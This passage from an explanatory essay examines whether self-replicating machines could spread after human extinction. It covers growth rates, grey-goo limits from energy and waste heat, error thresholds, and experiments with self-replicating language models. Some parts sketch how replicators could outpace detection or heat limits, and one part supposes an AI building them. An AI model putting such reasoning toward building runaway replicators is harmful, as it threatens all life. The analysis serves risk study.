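If people died out partway through a plan like this, the industry's survival would depend on how far it had progressed. In the early generations, operators on Earth control the robots remotely and engineers on Earth supply the know-how. An industry that had reached the third generation would lose its operators, its advisers and its supply of chips at once. At the sixth it could in principle carry on. But the plan is a spreadsheet model that its designers call very rough. It assumes that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build chipmaking machines on the Moon as easily as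 people build them on Earth, so it takes for granted most of what would be difficult without people.

### Copying faster than machines wear out

A population that could make every part might still die out if its machines broke too quickly. The average machine makes (lifetime ÷ copy time) copies of itself before it fails, and that number has to be more than 1. In terms of yearly growth,

growth rate = 1/copy time − 1/lifetime

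With a copy time of 2 years and a life of 6 years, the population grows at a rate of 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 a year and doubles every 2.1 years (0.693 ÷ 1/3). The table varies the copy time and keeps the life at 6 years.

| Copy time | Copies per lifetime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | Doubles every 10 months |
| 2 years | 3 | Doubles every 2.1 years |
| 4 years | 1.5 | Doubles every 8.3 years |
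| 6 years | 1 | No growth |
| 8 years | 0.75 | Halves every 17 years |

The rule treats copying as continuous, with new equipment starting work as soon as it is finished. This suits an industry better than a single machine that makes one copy at a time, and it explains why the first row shows a doubling in less than one copy time. The dividing line is the same for an industry and a single machine.

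In the last row the population is heading for extinction, but slowly. Ten thousand machines would take about 220 years to dwindle to one. A visitor after 50 years would find more than a thousand machines still copying themselves, and might well conclude that the population would last.

Small changes matter a great deal near the line between growth and decline. If better repairs raised the average life from six years to ten, a population of machines with an eight-year copy time would grow instead of shrinking, provided the repairs did not take so much working time that copying slowed down. Metzger and colleagues found that the speed of manufacturing relative to the mass of the machines was critical to their plan too. The 3D printers on sale at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At that speed, each generation would have to run for as long as ten years to produce the next. They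 hoped to reach 1 kilogram an hour by using the printers to make moulds and then casting the parts in metal.

### One machine or a whole industry

Von Neumann's replicator is a single machine that contains everything it needs. The alternative is an industry whose machines can copy themselves only collectively. Metzger and colleagues plan such an industry for the Moon, but avoid calling it a "self-replicator". They expect it to spread over many specialised sites, with perhaps one laboratory making chips for all the others.

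A machine that could copy itself alone would be far harder to wipe out, because one survivor in a suitable place could restart the whole population, as one bacterium can. But it would have to carry a mine, a refinery, a chip plant and an assembly shop, and its size would probably make it slow. Freitas and Merkle plotted copy time against mass for 126 species and nine actual or proposed machines. They found that copy time rose with roughly the fourth root of mass, so a replicator 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long. They concluded that machines a metre or more across would probably need months or years to copy themselves, unless they used molecular-scale manufacturing. The trend is well supported for animals and bacteria, but the evidence for machines is weak because most of the nine existed only on paper and their designers had estimated the copy times.

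Freitas and Merkle also argue that large replicators make little commercial sense, because an investor who wanted a millionfold expansion would have to wait 2 to 20 years and might end up with an obsolete factory. The wait would not be an obstacle for machines that had no investors.

An industry can use big, efficient, specialised plants, but it needs transport between them, and every essential plant has to survive. If only one site makes chips, a fire there could doom working machines on the other side of the planet. The industry could build a second chip plant, but that would slow growth elsewhere. Because an industry grows with no obvious moment of reproduction, its copy time is the time it takes to double.

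Machines left behind after human extinction probably could not rely on a compact replicator to copy themselves, because nobody has a design for one that could make its own chips.

### How fast an automated industry could double

Most published estimates assume a world that still has people, at least as owners and customers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, uses the financial return on buying robots to estimate that their number could double within months. It takes fruit flies as a guide to how fast industry could grow at its peak, but concedes that industry faces constraints that flies do not, such as planning permission. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, two of the group's researchers, Davidson and MacAskill, discuss the case for industry doubling every week. They expect three phases, beginning with AI that directs human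 workers, followed by replicators that run by themselves, and then manufacturing that places individual atoms.

Human extinction would end both planning permission and wages, and the return on a robot depends on the wages it saves. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks if it works around the clock. This calculation covers only prices. To make twice as many robots, an industry also needs more smelters, mines and power stations, which take much longer to build.

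Binder's main calculation allows for this, and it is the best available guide to what machines could do by themselves. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns, and assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that the economy puts everything it can into building more of itself. Von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand then gives the growth rate. In a simplified example, an industry has equipment worth 100 units and produces 70 units a year beyond what it needs to keep running. If all of that output goes into new equipment that starts work at once, the industry doubles in about a year.

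Binder's estimate for American industry with 2017 technology is also about a year. It remains well under two years after allowing for construction time, but is closer to two years than one if the economy runs on solar and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories need extra workers. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* shows that an economy can grow no faster than its slowest essential sector allows, so growth is limited if one such sector's equipment takes three years to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers need. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* finds that outside investment makes the first doubling happen sooner without changing the long-run growth rate. Salvage from a dead civilisation would presumably have the same effect.

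The most common objection is that some tasks will be too hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 could do that one. This reply works only if there are people to do the remaining task. After extinction, production would fall to zero if that task is essential. After a collapse, production would depend on how many people were left. An industry that needed the equivalent of ten million workers, with people doing 5% of the work, would require half a million people in the right places and willing to help.

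Physical work could take much longer to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example of a growth model in which machines take over mental tasks after 11.5 years and physical tasks after about 92. The gap follows from the numbers chosen for the example, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows how an economy could have highly capable software for decades and still need people for physical work.

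Forecasts of robot numbers may not show whether the robots can build more robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates "direct" growth, in which ordinary factories build the robots, from "replicative" growth, in which robots build more robots. Androids could in principle outnumber people through direct growth alone. The tens of thousands of humanoids shipped in 2026 all came from direct growth, which would stop if people vanished.

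Binder's estimate of one or two years is reasonable for an industry that can already make everything it needs to copy itself, but it is little help in judging whether machines would ever build such an industry. Energy supply and waste heat would eventually slow even that industry.

### What has been built so far

Freitas and Gilbreath's study listed milestones that are still a good measure of progress. A machine should first copy itself from finished parts and subassemblies, and then also make something useful. Next it should copy itself from simple feedstock, such as metal bars and plastic, and then from raw materials.

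Machines have reached only the first of these milestones, and only in very simple forms. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made blocks that, when shaken together in a tray, hooked up into copies of a starting pair. Jackrit Suthakorn, Gregory Chirikjian and colleagues later built a LEGO robot that could assemble a copy of itself from a few ready-made modules. It copied itself very quickly for its size because people had already done most of the work by preparing the modules.

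3D printers have gone furthest towards making their own parts. The RepRap, which began at the University of Bath in England, prints many of the plastic pieces for another RepRap, and in 2008 the first such copy started printing parts for a third. People still had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printer. It comes closer to production closure than the LEGO robot, but it can't assemble a copy of itself, which is all the LEGO robot can do.

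Robots have helped to make other robots for decades, with people doing the rest of the work. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open near Lake Yamanaka, where robots would do this with a supervisory staff of only 100. Such a plant depends on thousands of suppliers for its steel, motors and chips. If its staff and suppliers disappeared, it could keep building robots only until its supplies ran out.

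Work on a full replicator continues on a small scale. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* updates the NASA idea with a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it starts to copy itself. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* reports that Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, aims to build a machine that makes most of its own parts, including the metal ones. At first, Earth would supply the electronics, motors and sensors, which are much the same vitamins that the NASA team proposed to send in 1980.

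## How fast replicators could spread and what would stop them

An industry of large machines that could make all its own parts might double every year or two. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined bacteria-sized replicators that would copy themselves in minutes. He warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial bacteria could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) preferred the term *ecophagy* for replicators consuming the living world as material and fuel.

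Drexler knew that exponential growth could not last. In one of his examples, a replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there are 68 billion replicators. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, but the chemicals would run out long before then. Freitas, who had earlier co-edited NASA's study of a self-copying lunar factory, tried to work out what would slow replicators that could consume the whole biosphere.

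### Growth, wind and scarce elements

Freitas starts with replicators that have unlimited food and no other constraints. Their total mass after time *t* is

*M*(*t*) = *M*(0) × exp(*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the copy time. As in the growth rule for an industry, copying is continuous. The smallest replicator that Freitas thinks could digest living matter has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. It might copy itself in 100 seconds, using two arms that each make about a million placements a second. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg by his estimate and contains enough carbon for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. Growing from a single replicator to that mass would take

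100 s × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 s

or just over two hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and they can digest only a limited range of foods.

The two-hour estimate assumes that every replicator always has food beside it. Replicators that escaped at one place and drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second would need nearly a month to reach the far side of the world. Those in the middle would soon run out of food, leaving only those near the edge to make copies, so the eaten area would grow roughly with the square of time instead of exponentially. An attacker could speed up the spread by releasing replicators at many places at once. It would take about three days with 100 evenly spaced sites and six hours with 10,000. An accidental escape would therefore probably spread much more slowly than a planned attack, and after human extinction only another machine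 could distribute the replicators.

Replicators would also run short of particular elements, another example of the material closure problem. The designs that Freitas examined contain between 3.7 and 8% sulphur, but living matter contains only about 0.2%. A replicator would have to process 19 to 41 times its own mass of living matter to get enough sulphur, and copying could take that many times longer. At 41 times longer, a two-hour copying time would become about three and a half days. Better designs might use less sulphur.

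Energy would also limit how fast replicators could spread. They could get both carbon and fuel from living things, while ordinary rock has little of either. The plants and animals on a square metre of land hold about ten times the energy that the sun delivers there in a day. But Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat. A kilogram of wood has enough carbon for roughly 0.23 kg of replicators, and building them would release 23 MJ, but burning the wood supplies only 19 MJ. The replicators therefore could not convert all the wood's carbon using the wood alone as fuel, especially as any carbon they burned would escape as carbon dioxide. They would also need sunlight, which supplies energy more slowly.

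### Waste heat

The limit that Freitas considers most restrictive is the heat itself. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the rate rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. For any given surface temperature, the replicators can therefore release only so much heat:

heat available to replicators = 2.8 × 10⁷ × (temperature in kelvin)⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts

The second term is the sunlight that the Earth already has to radiate away. At 300 K (27 °C), the result is about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 2,600 times the power people use now.

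Replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds would reach that heat output at a total mass of 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, only about 0.001% of the mass of all life. Growing from one replicator to that mass would take less than two hours. After that, their total heat output could not rise if the temperature is to stay at 300 K, so each replicator would have to work half as fast whenever their number doubled. Freitas calculates that the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months, or about 20 months if the replicators keep warming to 4 °C.

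Those two totals are not comparable, because the 20 months covers only the last doubling, while the seven months also includes the earlier ones, which together take about as long as the last. On the same basis, the 4 °C case would take more than three years. A second inconsistency lengthens the estimates, because the heat calculation counts 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter, although less than a quarter of that matter becomes replicators. If the heat comes only from building 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators, the seven months falls to about four weeks.

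The 100 MJ matters just as much, because the time is proportional to it. It is Drexler's estimate for machines whose designers were not trying to save energy. Plants use less, about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take from the air. Drexler thinks 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. The table shows how long the last doubling would take, using Freitas's formula and his larger figure for the mass. His model leaves out the greenhouse effect, so its Earth starts at 281 K instead of the real 288 K, and 4 °C of warming brings it to 285 K.

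| Heat per kg | Surface held at 285 K | Held at 300 K | Held at 373 K (boiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4 months | 16 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 11 days | 38 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 27 hours | 4 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 23 minutes |

Within weeks of the paper's appearance, the programmer Hal Finney objected in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that the 100 MJ figure makes advanced machines less efficient than plants, even though saving energy would help replicators escape notice. Using 10 MJ instead would shorten the seven months to three weeks.

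### With nobody to stop them

Freitas concluded that people could deal with ecophagy because they would have warning. He recommended infrared satellites to look for hot spots and a research programme on defences, which might eventually include robots that hunt down replicators. After human extinction, there would be no monitoring or defence unless machines kept up a defence for reasons of their own. Survivors of a collapse might notice forests disappearing, but they would have no industry to build defences.

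Finney doubted that the defences would work even with people to run them. In one of Freitas's examples, tiny robots inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would take some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and that simpler replicators could destroy the world long before anyone developed it. The investor Peter McCluskey made a similar point in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (2000), noting that early detection often fails to contain wildfires, epidemics and invasions.

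Without people, the temperature ceilings also matter much less. Replicators would stay within 4 °C of warming only to avoid detection, and 300 K isn't a physical limit either. Unless their designers had made them slow down, they would keep replicating until the heat damaged them or their food. Freitas suggests the boiling point of water (the last column of the table) as one such limit, because replicators could no longer rely on chemistry in liquid water.

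In a follow-up message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Finney imagined replicators that spread worldwide before starting to multiply. The heat output that would eventually boil water is only about 70 times the output that causes 4 °C of warming, so the replicators would go from one to the other in six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes at 100 seconds per doubling. He concluded that the heat would kill everything long before the replicators had finished eating.

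Ten minutes is too short, because the formula gives the temperature the Earth would eventually reach. By Freitas's figures for heat capacity, even the heat output needed for boiling would take about four hours to warm the whole atmosphere by one degree, and more than six months to warm the oceans by one degree. But the replicators would be on the leaves they were eating, and still air insulates well, so plants would heat up much faster than the air above them. Finney's conclusion is probably right for life on land, but over hours or days instead of minutes.

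McCluskey suggested that replicators could get around the heat limit by moving heat from their advancing edge to places they had already stripped, or by killing first and digesting later. If they turned a tenth of the local living matter into copies and stored the rest, destruction could spread ten times as fast for the same heat. Killing a forest by cutting it to pieces, for example, could take far less energy than digesting it, so the heat limit slows the replicators' growth but does little to protect other life.

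Plant regrowth could also hold back slow replicators, even without people to stop them. As the replicators removed plants, carbon dioxide would build up and might help other plants grow. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to outpace this regrowth.

Freitas considered airborne replicators powered by sunlight and made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air, which might not need to consume living things. He thought it would be very difficult to build a replicator from those four elements alone. If each copied itself every 46 minutes, the descendants of one could block out the sun in about two days, ignoring the time needed to spread around the world. Their growth would then stop being exponential because they would shade one another. Freitas proposed sweeping them up with fine nets carried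 by defensive robots. Without such robots, particles of that size would take about 16 years to fall ten kilometres through still air.

He thought the highest near-term risk came from a simpler replicator that consumed one uniform material, such as road tar, tyres or the insulation on electrical wiring. People could look for such a replicator and clean it up. On an Earth without people, it might spread along abandoned roads and cables and ruin wiring that the remaining machines relied on.

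### An industry of large machines

Large machines would spread much more slowly but would eventually meet similar limits. People now use about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts) of power. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 8,750 times as much. If a self-sufficient industry started at today's level of power use and doubled it every two years, it would use as much power as that sunlight carries after about 13 doublings, or 26 years.

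Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give the general rule:

time to reach a limit = ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ growth rate

Because growth is exponential, even a much higher limit would add little time. Ten times as much sunlight would let this industry grow for less than seven more years. Slower growth would delay reaching the limit far longer. At 3% a year, the industry would take about 300 years to reach the limit set by the original amount of sunlight.

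In practice, growth would have to slow before year 26. The coal, oil, gas and uranium in Nachtrieb and Smith's tables would last about 1,000 years at today's rate of energy use, but only 17 years if use doubled every two years. Fusing the deuterium in seawater could keep the doubling going for 66 years, if the machines could build fusion plants and get rid of the heat. A solar-powered industry would run out of land between years 16 and 17. By Freitas's estimate, panels covering all the land on Earth would yield about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 300 times present energy use.

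Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. This waste heat now averages only 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the extra greenhouse gases that people have added. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the warming it causes. With their values for the Earth it becomes

warming = 288 × [(1 + *Q* ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1]

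where *Q* is waste heat in watts per square metre and 238 is the average sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The table applies the formula to an industry that starts at 20 terawatts, doubles every two years and runs on nuclear or fossil energy.

| Warming | Waste heat (W/m²) | Year reached | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 20 | 18 | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 12 °C | 42 | 20 | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals |
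| 42 °C | 172 | 24 | The Earth starts to lose its oceans |
| 85 °C | 432 | 27 | Water boils at the surface |

Nachtrieb and Smith's figures put boiling at about 29 years, because their model has no greenhouse effect and so starts from a colder Earth. The oceans would delay the warming in all these cases, but the heat doubles every two years, so a delay of a few years would not change the outcome much. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas 1999) gives about 10¹⁵ watts as a fairly generous upper limit for keeping the Earth's ecology intact. This industry would pass that limit in its twelfth year.

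Solar power on the ground warms the Earth less than nuclear or fossil power because most of the sunlight would have heated the planet anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the planet used to reflect. By Balbi and Lingam's formulas, perfectly black panels add at most about 30% as much heat as nuclear or fossil plants supplying the same energy. Covering the entire planet with them would warm it by about 27 °C. The industry could not heat the planet further without another source of energy, such as sunlight redirected by mirrors in space.

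Metals might run short before fuel or land. After 16 years the industry would have 256 times as much equipment as it started with, and it would need 256 times as much copper if its designs did not change. Scrap could not supply the increase, because recycling only returns metal that is already in use. The machines would have to mine poorer and poorer ores or switch to more common elements. Either might slow them, but nobody has good figures for an industry of this kind.

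On these figures, the whole expansion would take less than 30 years. An industry that met these limits could level off at its carrying capacity, the largest population that the available energy, material and space can sustain, or expand into outer space, rather than collapse. The limits would do little to protect wildlife or people who had survived a collapse, because many machines can work at temperatures that would kill both.

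### Could anyone build the tiny machines?

Large replicators would use parts that people already know how to make, but the basic objection to tiny ones is that chemistry may not allow them. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that making atoms react precisely takes a large, complicated molecule that holds and guides them, much as an enzyme does. A machine that depended on enzymes would be a lot like a living cell, with many of the same weaknesses. Drexler's defenders reply that Smalley refuted an unworkable method of his own invention, whereas Drexler had proposed pushing molecules together mechanically. The online essay *grey goo is unlikely* is also sceptical that tiny replicators could work in fundamentally different ways from living things and outdo them. Another essay, *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, objects that the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" sounds like established science when Eliezer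 Yudkowsky probably coined it.

Experiments show that mechanical placement works, at least on a small scale. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), which Freitas co-authored, describes work at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. The team fixed tall molecules, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap, to a silicon surface. They removed a molecule's cap with a voltage and moved a flat silicon chip towards the molecule until the carbon pair bonded to a prepared spot on the chip. When they pulled the chip back, the pair came away from the molecule and stayed on that spot.

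This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine pairs in an X, and also attached new pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. The hardest step succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports that on bare silicon the team succeeded only 40 to 60% of the time, which limited them to about five steps in a row. After they changed one atom in the molecule, the new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

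None of this used an enzyme, which weakens Smalley's objection. But the experiments are very far from a replicator. At 93% per step, the chance of placing nine pairs in a row without a mistake is about 52%. Freitas's smallest replicator has 70 million atoms, or 35 million pairs. An even chance of building it without a mistake would require a failure rate of about 1 in 50 million per pair. Finding and fixing mistakes would allow a much higher failure rate, and Blue and colleagues could already remove some stray silicon atoms. The team also worked in a near-perfect vacuum, mostly at −269 °C, and used a fresh molecule for each pair. A replicator that used forests as raw material would have to do its chemistry outdoors, in wet and dirty conditions, at something like a million operations a second.

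Even if such machines are possible, they may never exist. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler still considered runaway replicators physically possible, but argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Freitas thought that a replicator able to eat all kinds of living matter would take a long, deliberate effort to build and was highly unlikely to appear by accident. If people died out before building one, only an AI with a reason to build it and the necessary industry could do so.

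Living cells are microscopic replicators that have covered a planet, so replicators of this size are clearly possible in some form. An engineer could alter cells in ways that evolution cannot easily match. For instance, rewriting a microbe's genetic code might make it immune to every existing virus, but this requires changes across the whole genome at once, which evolution cannot easily make. Such a microbe would not need diamond parts or new chemistry, and it could keep multiplying after its makers were gone.

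## Whether copied machines would evolve

An engineered microbe would evolve whether or not its makers wanted it to, because cells copy their DNA imperfectly. A machine that builds its offspring from a digital file could copy that file perfectly, leaving no inherited differences for natural selection to act on. If some of these machines rusted early because they stood in a damp place, the next generation would be no more resistant to rust, since every machine would be built from the same file.

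Machines left behind by many manufacturers would differ from the start. Selection could make the fastest-copying designs more common, but it would stop once one design had displaced the rest. New designs would arise only if something introduced differences that later copies inherited.

### Where inherited differences could come from

The simplest source of inherited variation is a corrupted file. If a storage fault changes one number in the instructions for a gear, every machine built from that file will have the altered gear and pass on the altered file. A badly cast gear affects only one machine, because that machine builds its offspring's gears from the instructions in the file. Likewise, survivors of a collapse who repaired machines with whatever parts they could find would not change the next generation unless they also changed the file.

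Tools can also pass on errors. Suppose each lathe cuts the long screw that guides the cutting tool of the next lathe, and each new screw repeats the old one's errors and adds a random error of about a micrometre. After 100 generations the screws would typically be off by about 10 micrometres, because random errors partly cancel out. If wear always pushed the error in the same direction, they would be off by about 100 micrometres. A lathe that checked each screw against an independent standard, such as the wavelength of a laser, would not pass on the error.

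Machines could also change their designs on purpose. *The Next Evolution* describes several ways to do this that no animal or plant has. A machine could deliberately change its offspring's instructions, copy what it had learned directly into their control systems, or design a better model itself. When the book came out in 2020, its authors knew of no serious research on machines that design their successors. Some researchers have doubted that a machine could reliably pass on changes by inspecting its own body, but a machine that keeps its learning in a file would only have to copy the file.

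### The error threshold

Too many errors would destroy a design faster than selection could preserve it. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen, who was studying the evolution of molecules, worked out where the limit lies. Suppose a design file has *L* symbols and the copying process gets each one wrong with probability *p*. The share of exact copies is then (1 − *p*)^*L*. If the design leaves *s* times as many copies as the altered versions do, it can hold its own as long as

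*s* × (1 − *p*)^*L* > 1

When *p* is small, this becomes

*p* < ln(*s*) ÷ *L*

For a design file of 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes) and a twofold advantage, the limit is 0.693 ÷ 10¹², or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ errors per bit. At that rate, copies average 0.7 errors each and half of them are exact. The twofold advantage just makes up for the half that are not.

Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024), in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, simulated a harsher case in which any error is fatal. Each individual had two offspring and the error rate was 1% per symbol, which limits sequences to about 69 symbols. Populations with sequences of 70 or 71 symbols died out, and one with 69 declined very slowly. In Eigen's model, altered copies survive but do less well, so the population can continue while its best design disappears. According to *Mutation-selection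 dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011), a population below the threshold is a cloud of variants around the best sequence, while above it all sequences become about equally common.

The tolerable error rate grows only with the logarithm of the advantage, so a tenfold advantage allows an error rate just 3.3 times as high as a twofold advantage does. With an advantage of 1%, the tolerable rate falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ per bit.

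Spare capacity in the design matters more. *L* counts only the symbols that do harm when changed, so if 99% of the file made no difference, the limit would be 100 times higher. Velten and colleagues extended the rule to designs that can survive a few errors. Their equation implies that a design that survives one error but not two can tolerate about 2.4 times the error rate of a design that survives none, although their simplified formula gives only 1.7.

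The threshold is a rough guide for real machines, because Eigen's formula assumes one best design and treats every altered version as equally bad. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) warns that under other assumptions the tolerable error rate need not fall in proportion to length.

### What error correction does

If a machine copied its design file with one error per 10⁹ bits, its error rate would be about 1,400 times the threshold, and each copy would contain about 1,000 errors.

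The machine could instead make three independent copies, compare them bit by bit, and keep the value that at least two share. A bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies have an error in the same place. The chance of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁹)², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per bit, so the file would contain about 3 × 10⁻⁶ errors on average.

| Copies compared | Errors per bit | Errors left in the file |
|---|---|---|
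| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

With a majority vote among three copies, about one file in 330,000 would contain an error. The vote works only if the errors are independent. If the original file is already wrong, or a fault in the copying program affects all three copies in the same way, the majority will be wrong too.

Early life could not correct its errors so easily. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives an error rate of one per 100 to 1,000 units for chain molecules that copy without proofreading, which limits them to roughly that length. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes Eigen's paradox, in which a molecule that short could not hold the instructions for an error-correcting enzyme, but could not grow longer without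 one. Machines would avoid the problem because their engineers could give them error correction from the start. This would require some extra storage and a trivial amount of energy compared with building a machine.

Even so, a large population would produce some altered files. If it made a million copies a year and compared three versions of the file each time, about three copies a year would contain an error. If it compared five versions, an error would appear about once every 100 million years.

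### Tierra and Avida

Programs that copy themselves inexactly have been evolving since the early 1990s. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for processor time and memory. Thomas Ray, an ecologist, wrote a single program of 80 instructions that could copy itself, and arranged for occasional random errors. Its descendants included tens of thousands of different replicators. Some were parasites, which had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours'. Other programs became immune to the parasites, and new parasites got around the immunity. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports experiments in which the programs became up to 5.75 times as efficient within a few hours.

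Ray had to invent a new machine language for Tierra. He called the languages of real computers "brittle", because almost any random change to a working program breaks it. For the same reason, he doubted that computer viruses could evolve, even though they copy themselves. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and its programs find one another's code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses, so a small change is less likely to break a program.

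The physicist Christoph Adami started work on Avida soon afterwards because, according to *Digital Evolution*, he wanted a system for controlled experiments like those biologists run on bacteria. Avida's programs also copy themselves, and they get extra processor time for carrying out calculations. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* explains that most mutations do nothing, slow the program's copying or stop it, but a few speed it up.

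The copying instructions can themselves evolve in Tierra and Avida, but not in all such experiments. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, used surrounding software to copy small neural networks that controlled simulated games and robots, so selection could not improve or break the copying process. Networks that lived longer had more chances to reproduce. After about 300 networks had lived, one appeared that could balance a pole indefinitely, and its copies soon filled all 32 places in the population.

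### Language models that train their offspring

The closest experiments to evolving AI are in Arend Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). A language model is a program that learns to predict text and stores what it learns in a long list of numbers called weights. Copying the file of weights gives an exact duplicate, so models that reproduced that way would not evolve. Hintze therefore tried several ways of reproducing that allow errors.

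In the first, the model recites a text that Hintze calls its genome. A computer runs the text as a program, which builds a new model and trains it to recite the same text. Because the model picks each character with some randomness, it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations. Like von Neumann's machine, the system uses one description both as instructions and as something to copy. It all ran in a sealed environment with no network access.

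The first model had about 1.2 million weights. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of its 20 offspring were exact copies, and the mutations in all the others were fatal. One mutation, for example, garbled the name of the file where the new model should have been saved. When Hintze added passages that the computer copied but never ran, a harmless misspelling appeared in one of them, and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited it.

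To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze used a deliberately bad one. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 short lines that together set the model's size and how thoroughly it trained, so that a mutation could change the replicator slightly instead of breaking it. Each model in a population of 100 received the same amount of computing, and used some for its own training and the rest to produce offspring. Models that needed less computing to train therefore had more offspring, while more accurate models had more working offspring.

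The population nearly failed early, with only 7 to 12 working models out of 100 in the first three generations after the start. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, one that made the model slightly larger and one that made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

An earlier population died out in generation 18 because Hintze had chosen parents by how little training they did, without counting their working offspring. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, and its offspring could not reproduce. A machine industry that gave the most resources to the factories that built new factories fastest could fail the same way if nothing checked that the new ones worked.

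### What happened to everything else

Hintze also followed three individual lineages whose genomes carried extra material. The first contained a short story that the model had to copy but never used. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and shrunk from 2,141 characters to 1,282, and its meaning had drifted steadily. Meanwhile, selection for efficient copying cut the resources needed per copy more than 20,000-fold. The model also lost the component that lets language models relate distant parts of a text, which it did not need for recitation.

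The second lineage carried 100 facts, and selection did not depend on whether the model could answer questions about them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, though the model still answered 84 questions correctly.

The third lineage carried 64 letters that controlled a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. This time selection depended only on the agent's score. The genome included an instruction that varied those letters while leaving most of the rest unchanged. After 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one GPU, the controller was perfect, but the copying machinery had deteriorated. One early mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and a later one damaged the instruction that varied the letters.

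For machines, this suggests that any feature that did not help them make copies could decay if the instructions for it mutated. One example is safety equipment that only protected people.

### Populations that died out or stopped changing

In another experiment, without the training, each model output a memorized program that copied its weights and changed a few at random to produce the next generation. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, selecting for performance on the same block-catching task. The models initially handled half of the blocks correctly and improved on average to only 57 to 60%.

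At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage to the copying program built up faster than selection could remove it. Twelve others survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a small change stopped the computer from executing the instruction that altered the weights, and from then on every child was identical to its parent. These mutants took over because none of their offspring were broken. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies counted as failures, and all 80 died out.

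### Passing on what a real model knows

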